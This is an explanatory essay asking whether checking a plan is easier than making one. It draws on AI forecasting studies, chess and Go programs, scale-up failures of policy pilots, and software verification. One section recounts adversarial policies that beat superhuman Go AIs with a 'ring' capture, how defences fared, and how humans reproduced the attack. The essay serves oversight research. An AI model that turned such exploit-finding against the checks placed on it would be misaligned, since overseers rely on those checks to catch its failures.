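Earlier work on using language models to predict experimental results used easier or narrower tasks. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could predict the results of American survey experiments about as well as people could, but such experiments usually record answers that people give within minutes. In a neuroscience study from the same year, models had to tell a real summary of an experiment from a copy with altered results. Wen and colleagues consider this much easier than judging two independent ideas, because even a small model can get more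 than 80% right after training.

Forecasting tournaments cover a wider range of events, and AI systems have improved quickly at them. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems level with "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. On 5 September an AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

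Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. Its author, who works with one of the competing companies, still thinks AI is now close to human performance. He says a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. That makes checking a plan faster, but a planner can use the same tool.

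Tournament questions are mostly about what will happen, but a council deciding whether to introduce a charge has to know what will happen if it does and if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like these than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The systems have since improved, but the experts consulted for the article still thought they were worse than top superforecasters at such questions.

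Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the council's question. Suppose cities tend to introduce charges just after opening a new railway line. Traffic then usually falls in cities that adopt a charge, and a forecaster who predicts this will have a good record. But the trains may be responsible for most of the fall, in which case a council that introduced a charge without a new line would see a smaller one.

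### Choosing the best-rated of ten

A checker that badly misjudges the size of effects can still be useful for choosing between plans. If it doubles every effect, it will approve plans that miss their targets, but it will rank all the plans correctly.

Suppose the council receives ten charging schemes. Among schemes of this kind, the number of cars removed follows a bell curve with an average of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 4,000, and the target is 20,000. The checker rates all ten, and the council adopts the one with the highest rating. The highest of ten values from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the ratings also follow a bell curve and have correlation r with the true effects, only a fraction r of this advantage is real, so the expected gain over a random choice is

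r × 1.54 × 4,000 cars

The table also gives each correlation as the chance that the checker ranks two schemes correctly, the kind of figure Wen and colleagues report.

| Correlation between ratings and effects | Ranks two schemes correctly | Average cars removed by top-rated scheme | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15,000 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 16,800 | 21% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 18,700 | 35% |
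| 1 | 100% | 21,200 | 67% |

A checker with a correlation of 0.3 roughly doubles the chance of meeting the target, which could be very valuable for a few days' work. But the scheme it chooses will still miss the target about four times in five. The council would be right to let this checker pick the scheme, but it shouldn't treat the choice as evidence that the scheme will succeed.

The winning rating will also be too high, like the top score of the planner who simulated a million plans. If the ratings estimate the number of cars removed and vary as much as the true effects do, the top rating will average 21,200 cars, but the scheme that received it will remove only 16,800. For the same reason, Duckworth and Milkman advise reducing the estimated effect of the best performer in a large trial.

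The gain depends on how much the schemes differ. If their standard deviation were 400 cars instead of 4,000, the same checker would add only about 180 cars. The gym programmes were probably closer to this case, since most had small effects that were hard to tell apart. People may find it easier to rank road charges if some are much better than others.

### Skill at making the same plans

These experiments mostly measure short-term effects. The gym programmes ran for four weeks, and only 8% of them had a significant, measurable effect afterwards. A forecaster who correctly predicted the four-week result could still be wrong about the effect over a year. The experiments also don't establish whether an intervention would still work on a much larger scale.

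Researchers also chose plans that they could test. They can easily send different text messages to people at random, but Duckworth and Milkman note that laws and policies are harder to assign this way and may include many of the most effective solutions. The research proposals had to be feasible within three months. A city-wide road charge differs from all of these plans, and checkers may be better or worse at judging it.

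Almost none of these studies measured how good the same people were at making plans, which is the biggest omission for the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth. The economists predicted the effects of treatments but didn't have to invent any. Wen and colleagues' experts compared other people's ideas, and nobody tested whether they could have produced better ones in the same time. In the flu study, the scientists who judged the messages had designed some of them, but the published analysis compared their forecasting with lay people's, not with their own designing.

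To test whether checking a plan is easier than making one, researchers could ask each participant to design one scheme and choose another from a set designed by other people. They would record the hours spent on each task and then carry out every scheme. The chosen schemes would have to do better than schemes drawn at random from the same sets, because otherwise any success would be due to their designers. If an hour of choosing reliably led to results as good as a week of designing, checking would be easier for plans of that kind.

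## Superhuman game play and human judgement of moves

Board games remove most of the obstacles to checking a plan. In chess and Go, the rules determine exactly what each move does, both players see the whole board, and anyone can freely return to a position and try again. The best programs are also far stronger than any person. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' scores. No human Go player has passed 3,900, while DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

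People can still judge many moves. A beginner can confirm that a move is legal or that it gives away a queen. A club player can follow a long attack if every move is a check, because a check leaves few replies. Quiet moves whose benefits appear much later are harder to judge, even for grandmasters.

### Why "this move wins" has no short proof

A move wins if the player has an answer to every reply, to every reply after that, and so on to the end of the game. If the opponent always has 30 legal replies, a full proof of checkmate in three moves has to cover 900 lines of play, and a proof of checkmate in ten has to cover about 20 trillion. Real proofs can be much shorter, because different lines often reach the same position, but most are still too long for anyone to read.

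Checking a move is also nearly as hard as finding one. A planner that could check whether any given move wins could find a winning move, if there is one, by checking each legal move. With 30 legal moves, this would take at most 30 times as much work as checking one. By contrast, factoring a large number with known methods takes vastly more work than checking the factors.

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess, extended to boards of any size, is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with some power of the input's length. It contains PP and PSPACE, which include many problems about uncertain plans. Theorists have proved that no quick method solves any EXPTIME-complete problem, whether or not P equals NP. If every winning position had a short proof that could be checked quickly, NP would equal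 EXPTIME, which theorists consider very unlikely. The ordinary board has finitely many positions, though, and computers have solved some endings completely.

### Wins that nobody can explain

An endgame tablebase lists every position with a given set of pieces and the result if both sides play perfectly. To build one, a program starts with all the checkmates and works backwards. It marks the positions from which White can give checkmate in one move, then those in which every Black move leads to a marked position, and repeats this until it finds no more. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces and cover more than 400 trillion positions.

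A beginner can check a move by looking it up in a table. Another program can verify the table by comparing each entry with the entries one move away. Each comparison is easy, but the table, which serves as the witness, is enormous. Even a partial table for eight pieces, which the chess site Lichess released in *Op1*, takes almost 70 trillion bytes.

The longest forced checkmate in the seven-piece tables takes 549 moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports that the longest eight-piece win Marc Bourzutschky found takes 584, though some people had expected wins of more than 1,000. The 584 moves lead either to checkmate or to a won ending with fewer pieces, so the full game could last longer. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands earlier wins of more than 200 moves no better than someone who learned the game yesterday.

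Tablebases have also overturned expert judgements. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling claimed that a lone knight could draw against two bishops by setting up a certain defensive position. More than a century later, tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 78 moves.

An endgame table can be proved correct for a specification that leaves out a rule that matters to the player. Under tournament rules, either player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Some tables ignore this rule, so some of the wins they list would be draws in a real game.

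A planner may even find the right move without being able to confirm it. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes a position in which Black has only one winning move. A strong program with six-piece tablebases chose that move after a minute on a laptop but rated Black as only slightly better. It took an eight-piece tablebase to show that the move wins. In this case, finding the move took far less work than proving that it wins.

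### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely played so early. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. One of the English-language commentators called it a very strange move, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous year, also found it odd at first, but then saw how the stone worked with others across the board and called the move beautiful.

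AlphaGo won that game and the match, 4–1. Fan had come to judge the move by understanding it, but for many other people the result made it famous. One win is weak evidence that a particular move was good. Suppose AlphaGo had an 80% chance of winning if move 37 was good and a 75% chance if it was useless. Someone who thought these equally likely should be only about 52% confident that the move was good after seeing AlphaGo win. In the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected move, and AlphaGo responded with several odd moves that were mistakes. A commentator who had learned from move 37 to trust AlphaGo's strange moves would have been wrong about those.

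More games would give a better answer. To reliably detect a difference between win rates of 75% and 80%, researchers would need programs to play about 1,100 games continuing from move 37 and as many from a conventional alternative, which is feasible. But the result would show which move works better for those programs, and a person who can't follow up that move correctly might do worse with it.

A checker can also use a stronger program to judge moves, which is quick, but the program may be wrong. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts how AlphaGo Master beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017, then lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero a few months later. Master would have judged moves better than any person, but evidently it still misjudged many.

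### Learning to recognise the moves

Go players improved once they could study with such programs. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Choi and colleagues found the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a free program became available in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two points above its earlier level. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. Shin and colleagues found good evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers did.

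Shin and colleagues (2023) found that after these programs appeared, greater novelty in human play was associated with better decisions. This suggests that players were learning to find good moves outside the traditional repertoire. But the studies use programs to score the moves, so they directly measure whether people play moves that the programs rate highly. Players can do this partly by memorising openings, which wouldn't help them judge an unfamiliar move.

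*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond openings and measures how strongly the fate of each group of stones is tied to the fate of others. A high score means many connected fights are still undecided. In professional games from 1980 to 2026, the scores began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed high. The rise began before AlphaGo, which therefore can't have started it but may have accelerated it. Professionals' error rates still rise as fights accumulate, whereas the programs' seem to stay low, so people appear to have learned to enter complicated positions before learning to handle them.

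In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people chess concepts taken from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it rejected, and searched its neural network for patterns of activity that were stronger in the preferred line. They treated each pattern as a possible concept, and kept it only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero solve new positions and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters.

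Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-stage test. Each player first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions but no verbal explanation. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
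|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to make a later queen sacrifice that would otherwise have lost. The purpose of the first move is much clearer once someone has seen the whole line.

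Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group practising on other puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. The filters also favoured concepts that were easy to teach, so the results reveal little about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge. The grandmasters had to find moves rather than judge proposed ones, so the test doesn't compare checking with planning. The study still weakens the argument that a checker needs a model that matches the planner's, because a few worked examples may have conveyed part of what these experts lacked.

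### Where strong programs are blind

A person who can't understand a program's moves might trust them because the program almost always wins. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, shows a weakness in relying on that record. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The second program learned to lure KataGo into surrounding a small group with a ring of stones, then captured the unprotected ring. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although it otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

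KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against them. In the results below, the defenders examined 65,536 positions before each move, although KataGo needs only about 64 to play better than people.

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
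|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks the program had already faced, but new versions of the ring attack still succeeded against all three defences. People find these versions much alike and about equally easy to stop. Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Human experts can reproduce several of the attacks. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for later networks.

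Asking a second program might not have exposed the problem, because the ring attack also works against other leading Go programs. Their winning records didn't expose it either, because normal opponents seldom create such positions. A checker who relies on a program's record will miss any weakness that its past games didn't test.

This case gives some support to both sides of the dispute about checking. People far weaker than KataGo can see that the ring is in danger and correct KataGo's move, as Christiano would expect. But it took a program trained specifically to beat KataGo to reveal the weakness, which fits Wentworth's worry that checkers don't know where to look.

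### What carries over from games

In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that an AI system can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, verified its choice of move by searching through possible continuations. It did not verify its formula for scoring positions, which people had tuned, or its description of what each move does. Programmers can write that description accurately for chess. Sutton contrasted this with everyday decisions, such as taking a bagel to a colleague's office without knowing whether she will be there.

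Later programs closed part of this gap. AlphaZero taught itself to score positions, and in 2020 DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict whichever consequences of a move it needed for planning. But MuZero could test its predictions in millions of games played by the real rules, while the council has only one city in which to test its own.

Checking a road charge is easier than checking a chess move in one respect. The council's plan doesn't need an answer to every possible reaction, because most drivers just want to get to work and aren't looking for the most damaging reply, as a chess opponent would. But some drivers will look for ways around the charge, and for them the Go attacks are a closer comparison. If the scheme exempts taxis, for example, the council should ask how many people could register their cars as taxis, even if nobody did so in the cities that tried the scheme.

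Officials also can't learn to judge road charges the way Go players learned to judge moves. A player can have a program evaluate hundreds of moves in an evening, but an official may see the results of only a few schemes in a career. The official may therefore have to rely on the consultant's record. If all twenty of the consultant's successful schemes were in cities with good trains, that record is little evidence of how well he can plan for a city without them.

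## Field trials: pilot projects and what happens when they are scaled up

The council can try the consultant's scheme on a small part of its own city instead of relying on his record in others. A pilot lets officials measure the scheme's effect there rather than forecast it. They don't need to understand why drivers give up their trips if they can count how many do.

They do need something to compare the count with, because traffic also changes with fuel prices and the weather. A randomised pilot provides a comparison group by choosing at random who gets the plan. Suppose the council fits trackers to 2,000 cars and randomly picks 1,000 of the drivers to pay five euros for each day they enter the centre. The two groups differ only by chance at the start, so if their behaviour later differs by more than chance can explain, the charge must be the cause. If 300 of the drivers subject to the charge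 stop coming, and 50 of the others do, the charge has kept away 25% of the drivers subject to it, give or take about three percentage points.

This result holds for those drivers, in those weeks, with 99% of the city's drivers paying nothing. To conclude that a city-wide charge will keep away 25,000 cars, the council must also assume that none of these conditions affects the result.

The drivers in the pilot may not be typical of the city's drivers. Suppose the charge deters 35% of people who live near a railway station and 10% of everyone else. If 60% of the drivers in the pilot live near a station, the pilot's average is 25%. If only 20% of the city's drivers do, the city-wide figure is 15%, and the scheme misses its target. The council can make this correction from the pilot's data only if it recorded where the drivers live.

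Other effects depend on how many people pay. The buses can easily carry the pilot's 250 extra passengers. If the whole city pays and 25,000 people look for seats on buses with room for 15,000, the other 10,000 may go back to their cars.

A pilot can also distort its own comparison. Suppose the council charges drivers to use one bridge and compares its traffic with that on a free bridge, and 2,000 drivers switch to the free one. The comparison shows a gap of 4,000 cars, even though the total number of cars on the roads hasn't fallen.

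### Small classes in Tennessee and California

In the late 1980s Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to small or larger classes in a trial called STAR. Chingos (2012), in *Class Size and Student Outcomes*, notes that much smaller classes raised achievement, and that state laws on class size became particularly popular afterwards. In 1996 California passed a law to cut classes in the first four years of school from about 30 pupils to 20, at a cost of more than a billion dollars a year.

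Cutting class sizes from 30 to 20 requires 50% more teachers. *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement* (Jepsen and Rivkin, 2009) reports that the reform created 25,000 teaching posts in two years, and that many went to people without experience or full certification. Some experienced teachers left schools in poor areas for new posts in richer ones.

Jepsen and Rivkin estimated the effects of class size and teacher experience by comparing grades and years within the same schools. Having ten fewer pupils per class raised a school's average score by 0.10 standard deviations of school averages in mathematics and 0.06 in reading. Having a first-year teacher, rather than one with at least two years' experience, lowered scores by 0.10 and 0.07. A child who moved from a large class with an experienced teacher to a small class with a new one therefore gained almost nothing.

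Most children weren't in that position. If the share of first-year teachers rose by 20 percentage points, for example, the average loss in mathematics would be 0.02, a fifth of the gain. The losses were larger in schools with mostly black pupils, where an earlier analysis by Jepsen and Rivkin found that weaker teaching cancelled some, and sometimes all, of the benefit. The problem eased within a few years, because the share of inexperienced teachers fell almost to its old level.

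STAR couldn't have revealed this problem. It compared small and large classes while holding teacher quality constant, and Tennessee didn't have to staff new classrooms across the whole state to run it. A checker could have spotted the risk with simple arithmetic about the number of teachers, but estimating its size would have required a model of who would apply for the jobs.

California also made its results hard to check. It had no statewide tests until the 1997–98 school year, so nobody could compare scores before and after the reform. By 1998, over 90% of schools had joined the reform in the first two grades, which left few schools for comparison. If the state had used a lottery to decide which schools got smaller classes first, it could have measured the effects of the reform as it spread, including any shortage of teachers.

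### One contract, two employers

Different organisations may deliver the same written plan differently. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested this in 192 state primary schools. A third got no extra teacher. The rest received money to hire one on a fixed-term contract, which the school could end if the teacher performed badly. The charity World Vision ran the scheme in half of the funded schools, and the government in the other half.

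After 17 months, scores in the charity's schools were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in the schools without an extra teacher. In the government's schools, the gain was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Both figures adjust for the schools' test scores before the trial. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12, and neither the gains nor the difference between them is statistically significant. Bold and colleagues have good reason to adjust, because the government's schools happened to start with higher scores, but the contrast is less certain than the adjusted figures alone suggest.

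Bold and colleagues' explanation involves both politics and administration, though they consider it more tentative than the test results. In October 2010, four months after the trial began, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Teachers in the government's part of the trial could reasonably expect to benefit too, which would have weakened their incentive to work hard to get their contracts renewed. These teachers also waited longer for their pay, and their schools received fewer monitoring visits.

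The trial also varied the teachers' pay and whether parents on the school committee received training in how to supervise them. Higher pay combined with this training produced a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations. The government's schools did best when officials also chose the teachers centrally, but only four schools had that combination. The national programme left out the training, so it most resembled a version that had performed poorly in the trial.

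Political pressure had forced the government to hire teachers nationally before these results were known. In September 2011, a month before the final tests, the government made all 18,000 teachers permanent. The temporary contracts that the pilot was testing were therefore no longer national policy when it ended.

### A bus fare for the hungry season

In northern Bangladesh, many poor families go hungry in the weeks before the main harvest, when farm work is scarce and food is expensive. Some send a family member to work elsewhere. A programme called No Lean Season offered families a loan of around $12 to cover the bus fare and a few nights' lodging.

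*The path to scale* (VoxDev, 2017), an article by people involved in the programme, reports that the first trial raised the share of households sending a migrant from 36% to 58%. People in households that received the offer ate 550 to 700 more calories a day. A preliminary paper, *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023), compares this trial with later ones. The table shows the effects in the two districts where the pilots took place.

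| Year | Households with access to a loan | Rise in share sending a migrant |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1,292 | 22 points |
| 2014, loans for 14% of eligible households in a village | 5,764 in both 2014 groups | 25 points |
| 2014, loans for 70% of eligible households in a village | | 40 points |
| 2017 | 158,014 | 4 points, not statistically significant |
| 2018 | 143,721 | 12 points |

To test whether so many migrants had run out of jobs to fill, Mitchell and colleagues kept one village without loans in the middle of each area that received them, and compared it with villages far from any loans. Competition for jobs should have reduced migration from the villages in the middle, but slightly more people left them than left the distant ones. The programme therefore seems to have encouraged neighbouring villagers to migrate instead of crowding them out. The 2014 results also suggest that migration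 is easier when many people from the same village go.

Mitchell and colleagues blame the way loan officers chose whom to approach. Suppose a village has 100 eligible households. In 35, someone would migrate anyway, in 40 someone would go only with a loan, and in 25 nobody would go. An officer has time to arrange 40 loans. If he starts with the households already planning to send someone, he lends to those 35 and to five that need a loan, so migration rises from 35 households to 40. If he lends only to households that need a loan, it rises to 75. In both cases, he records 40 loans and 40 migrants.

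The lender judged its officers by the number of loans, so they had a reason to seek out people who already planned to travel, who are much easier to find than people who would travel if they had the money. In 2018, only just over half of the households that should have received an offer remembered one, and those most likely to migrate anyway were also the most likely to remember. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that officers tried almost twice as hard to reach these households as to reach those that needed the loan. This evidence is indirect, because people with travel plans may simply remember an offer better.

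In both 2008 and 2018, about 41% of eligible households took a loan and sent a migrant. Anyone who relied on the programme's records would have been misled, because only the comparison with villages without loans revealed that the estimated effect had fallen from 22 points to 12. That fall alone could be due to chance, but the falls from the 2014 figures are too large to be explained that way.

In 2018 the loans had no effect in the districts that were new to the programme. These districts bordered the original ones, and their households had similar incomes, education and histories of migration. A correction like the one for drivers near stations wouldn't have predicted the failure, because the records showed no difference between the two populations.

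The pilots may also have been less consistent than the table suggests. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, counted four trials up to 2017. Two found strong benefits, and two found no significant rise in migration. The 2017 trial was the first at large scale, so at least one smaller trial had already found no such rise.

Evidence Action, the non-profit behind the programme, closed it in 2019. In *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, the organisation cited the 2017 results and its split from its local partner over alleged bribery, which an independent investigation couldn't corroborate. It added that the decision didn't mean migration subsidies don't work, and later described their cost-effectiveness as unclear.

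### Pilots that got lucky

An effect can also seem to shrink because the pilot overestimated it. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published trials of nudges with 126 trials run by two American government nudge units. The units recorded every trial they ran, so the 126 include failures as well as successes.

| | Published trials | Nudge-unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 26 | 126 |
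| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average rise in share taking the desired action | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

To see how luck could produce such a gap, suppose that every nudge has the same true effect, an increase from 26% to 27.4%. Each pilot gives the nudge to 484 people and compares them with 484 others. Chance differences between the groups give the estimate a standard error of

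√(2 × 0.26 × 0.74 / 484) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means 5.5 points. No pilot can reach this threshold unless luck multiplies the true effect about four times. Around 7% of them will.

We can also calculate how large the successful results will look. If estimates follow a bell curve around the true effect τ with standard error σ, the average of those above a threshold k is

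τ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (k − τ)/σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of the curve above z. With τ = 1.4, σ = 2.8 and k = 5.5, the average estimate among pilots that pass is about 6.8 points. A government that tried a hundred such nudges and adopted the seven or so that passed would expect almost five times the benefit it got. With 10,006 people in each group, about 62% of pilots would pass, and their average estimate would be only 1.8 points.

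The published trials show signs of this selection. In a 2020 version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos found that trials whose best result was just significant outnumbered those whose best result just missed significance by more than four to one. They estimated that researchers wrote up and published only about one in ten trials without a significant result. In the final version, they attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

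Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. The published ones more often involved meeting people in person, while the government units usually sent letters or emails. Because the comparison doesn't follow the same nudges from small trials to large ones, it can't show how much any particular nudge's effect shrank when it was scaled up.

A council can correct for luck without a larger programme by repeating the seven winning pilots with new people. Their average result would be close to 1.4 points, and the repeats would cost 7% as much as the original hundred pilots. But repeating a pilot wouldn't have revealed California's shortage of teachers or the loan officers' incentives, because neither would have been present in a small trial.

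### Designing a pilot for the full programme

The economist John List and his colleagues recommend planning for scale before the pilot begins. They advise researchers to choose typical sites and participants, and to repeat a promising result before anyone relies on it. In 2024 List proposed that ordinary trials include an extra group, which would receive the plan under the constraints it would face at full size. For a class-size trial, this could mean hiring the kind of teachers who would still be available after the state had filled thousands of other posts.

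The government's schools in Kenya were a group of this kind, and without them the trial would have supported expansion. They were also a more realistic test than anyone had planned, because the hiring of 18,000 teachers provoked a national union while the trial was running. A trial with 64 government teachers wouldn't normally have done that.

Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues argued in 2017 for a series of trials, each closer to the final programme. Their main example is the Indian charity Pratham, which groups children for teaching by what they can already do instead of by age. The method worked when volunteers used it but had little effect when government teachers only received training in it. It worked in government schools once they set aside time for it each day and had supervisors to support the teachers. Anyone relying on a single trial at one of these stages would have been wrong about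 at least one of the others.

No Lean Season also grew in stages, but so much changed in the last step that it is hard to tell what went wrong. Between 2014 and 2017 the number of households with access to a loan grew 27-fold. At the same time, the programme entered new districts and stopped requiring that families had missed meals in the past, and the researchers no longer supervised the lender closely. Changing these one at a time would have taken longer but made the cause easier to find.

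Even so, checking the large programme took much less work than running it. The 2017 survey was designed to cover 20 households in each of 190 villages, or 3,800 in total, while more than 150,000 households were eligible for loans. Choosing the villages by lot cost almost nothing extra. A city that must introduce a charge gradually anyway can likewise draw lots for the order in which districts join.

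The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects that even several successful trials don't establish that a plan will work somewhere else, because a plan works only in combination with other conditions, which she calls support factors. Smaller classes need spare classrooms and good teachers, and a road charge works only if drivers have another way to get to work. She and the economist Angus Deaton have argued that using a result in a new setting is a separate problem from obtaining it. On this view, the council should list the conditions that made the pilot work and check that each will still hold when the plan is scaled up.

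That list is a small world model, and it may be much easier to build than a model that predicts the whole effect. But someone still has to think of the right items. VoxDev's November 2017 article lists side effects that the Bangladesh team had considered, including political unrest and damage to the networks through which poor families help each other. It describes delivery problems only in general terms, and does not mention officers lending to people who would have travelled anyway.

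The case for staged trials rests largely on such histories and on models. Naguib, one of Mitchell's co-authors, modelled funders deciding what to support and when to test it again. Funders who relied on a single study did much worse than those who timed new evaluations carefully, but even the best strategy fell well short of the ideal. The model supports repeated testing in principle, but to measure how much it helps in practice, researchers would need to follow many programmes that expanded in different ways, including those that failed.

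### When a forecast is still necessary

If a plan can be carried out only once or can't be reversed, planners must check it with models and tests of its parts. For example, a city can't build a tenth of a dam to see whether the valley floods. Yudkowsky's pivotal act is an extreme case because its purpose is to change the whole world at once.

Some effects appear only at full scale. Charging every driver in a district can show whether its buses fill up, whereas charging scattered drivers can't. But if the effect occurs through a national market, such as the one for teachers, there may be no separate region to compare. The council might then learn more from a survey of bus capacity or job applications than from another pilot.

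Harms can also be too slow or too rare for a trial to detect. A ten-year pilot of CFCs in a thousand kitchens would have shown no harm. A danger that affects one migrant household in 30,000 would have had only about a 4% chance of appearing among the 1,292 households offered a loan in 2008. In January 2019, a truck accident at a brick kiln killed 13 sleeping migrants, five of them from households in No Lean Season. Evidence Action had considered the risks of migration in advance, but a small trial couldn't have measured the risk of such an accident.

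People may also behave differently because they know a trial will end. During a three-month road charge, some drivers will postpone trips to the centre until it is free again, which tends to make the pilot overstate the lasting fall in traffic. Others would respond only to a permanent charge, as Lucas's objection suggests, which tends to make the pilot understate it. The traffic count combines both errors, and the council can't tell which is larger without forecasting what drivers would do under a permanent charge.

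## The record of software verification

A programmer can run a new program within seconds and again after every change, whereas a pilot of a road charge takes months. Christiano and Wei both offer software as an example of work that is easier to check than to make. The council's scheme would also need a program to read number plates and work out what each driver owes, and checking that program looks much easier than forecasting traffic. But there are limits to how well software can be checked, and some of them also apply to plans.

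### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about the behaviour of programs, meaning which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Suppose the question is whether a program always returns the right charge, and someone submits this one:

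```
def charge(vehicle):
    run(P)
    return 0 if vehicle == "ambulance" else 5
```

Here P stands for any other program. If P halts, the last line returns the right amount for every vehicle. If P runs forever, the full program never returns anything, so it is wrong. A method that could determine whether any program of this form is correct could therefore determine whether any given P halts.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If one existed, someone could write a program that applies the method to its own text. The program would loop forever if the verdict was "halts" and stop if the verdict was "runs forever", so either verdict would be wrong.

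Strictly, these theorems apply to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many possible states, so a checker could in principle follow a program until it halts or returns to an earlier state. But for a computer with one gigabyte of memory, the number of possible states is more than two billion digits long.

Programmers can still write programs that are easy to check, despite Rice's theorem. Anyone could see that the program above is right if it didn't include the line that runs P. They can also avoid loops with no obvious end, or explain why each loop must finish.

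The theorem matters more to people who receive programs from others, because they don't control how those programs are written. An automatic checker that always gives an answer and never approves a wrong program must reject some correct ones. The council can return a doubtful program and ask for a clearer one, as Christiano suggests, but a bank that has depended on the same code for forty years may have no one to ask.

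### Tests and the right answer

Most programmers check code by running it on examples. Each test covers one input, and even a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Testers have to choose a few inputs and hope that the program behaves similarly on the rest.

Testers also have to know the right output for each input, which researchers call the oracle problem. The right charge for an ambulance on an emergency call is easy to state, but the rules may not settle the charge when a mechanic drives the ambulance to a garage. Nobody knows the right output for a program that simulates next year's traffic.

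Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by checking how outputs relate to one another. For example, a tester can check that unpacking a compressed file restores the original without knowing what the compressed file should contain.

Tests can define a correct answer wrongly even after experts have reviewed them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from open-source projects, which AI companies have used to compare their models. A model receives a description of a fault and the project's code, and succeeds if its repair passes tests that it can't see. Three engineers independently reviewed each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

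OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that one of the company's models didn't consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that at least 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The share for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because the audit left out the tasks the model solved consistently, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

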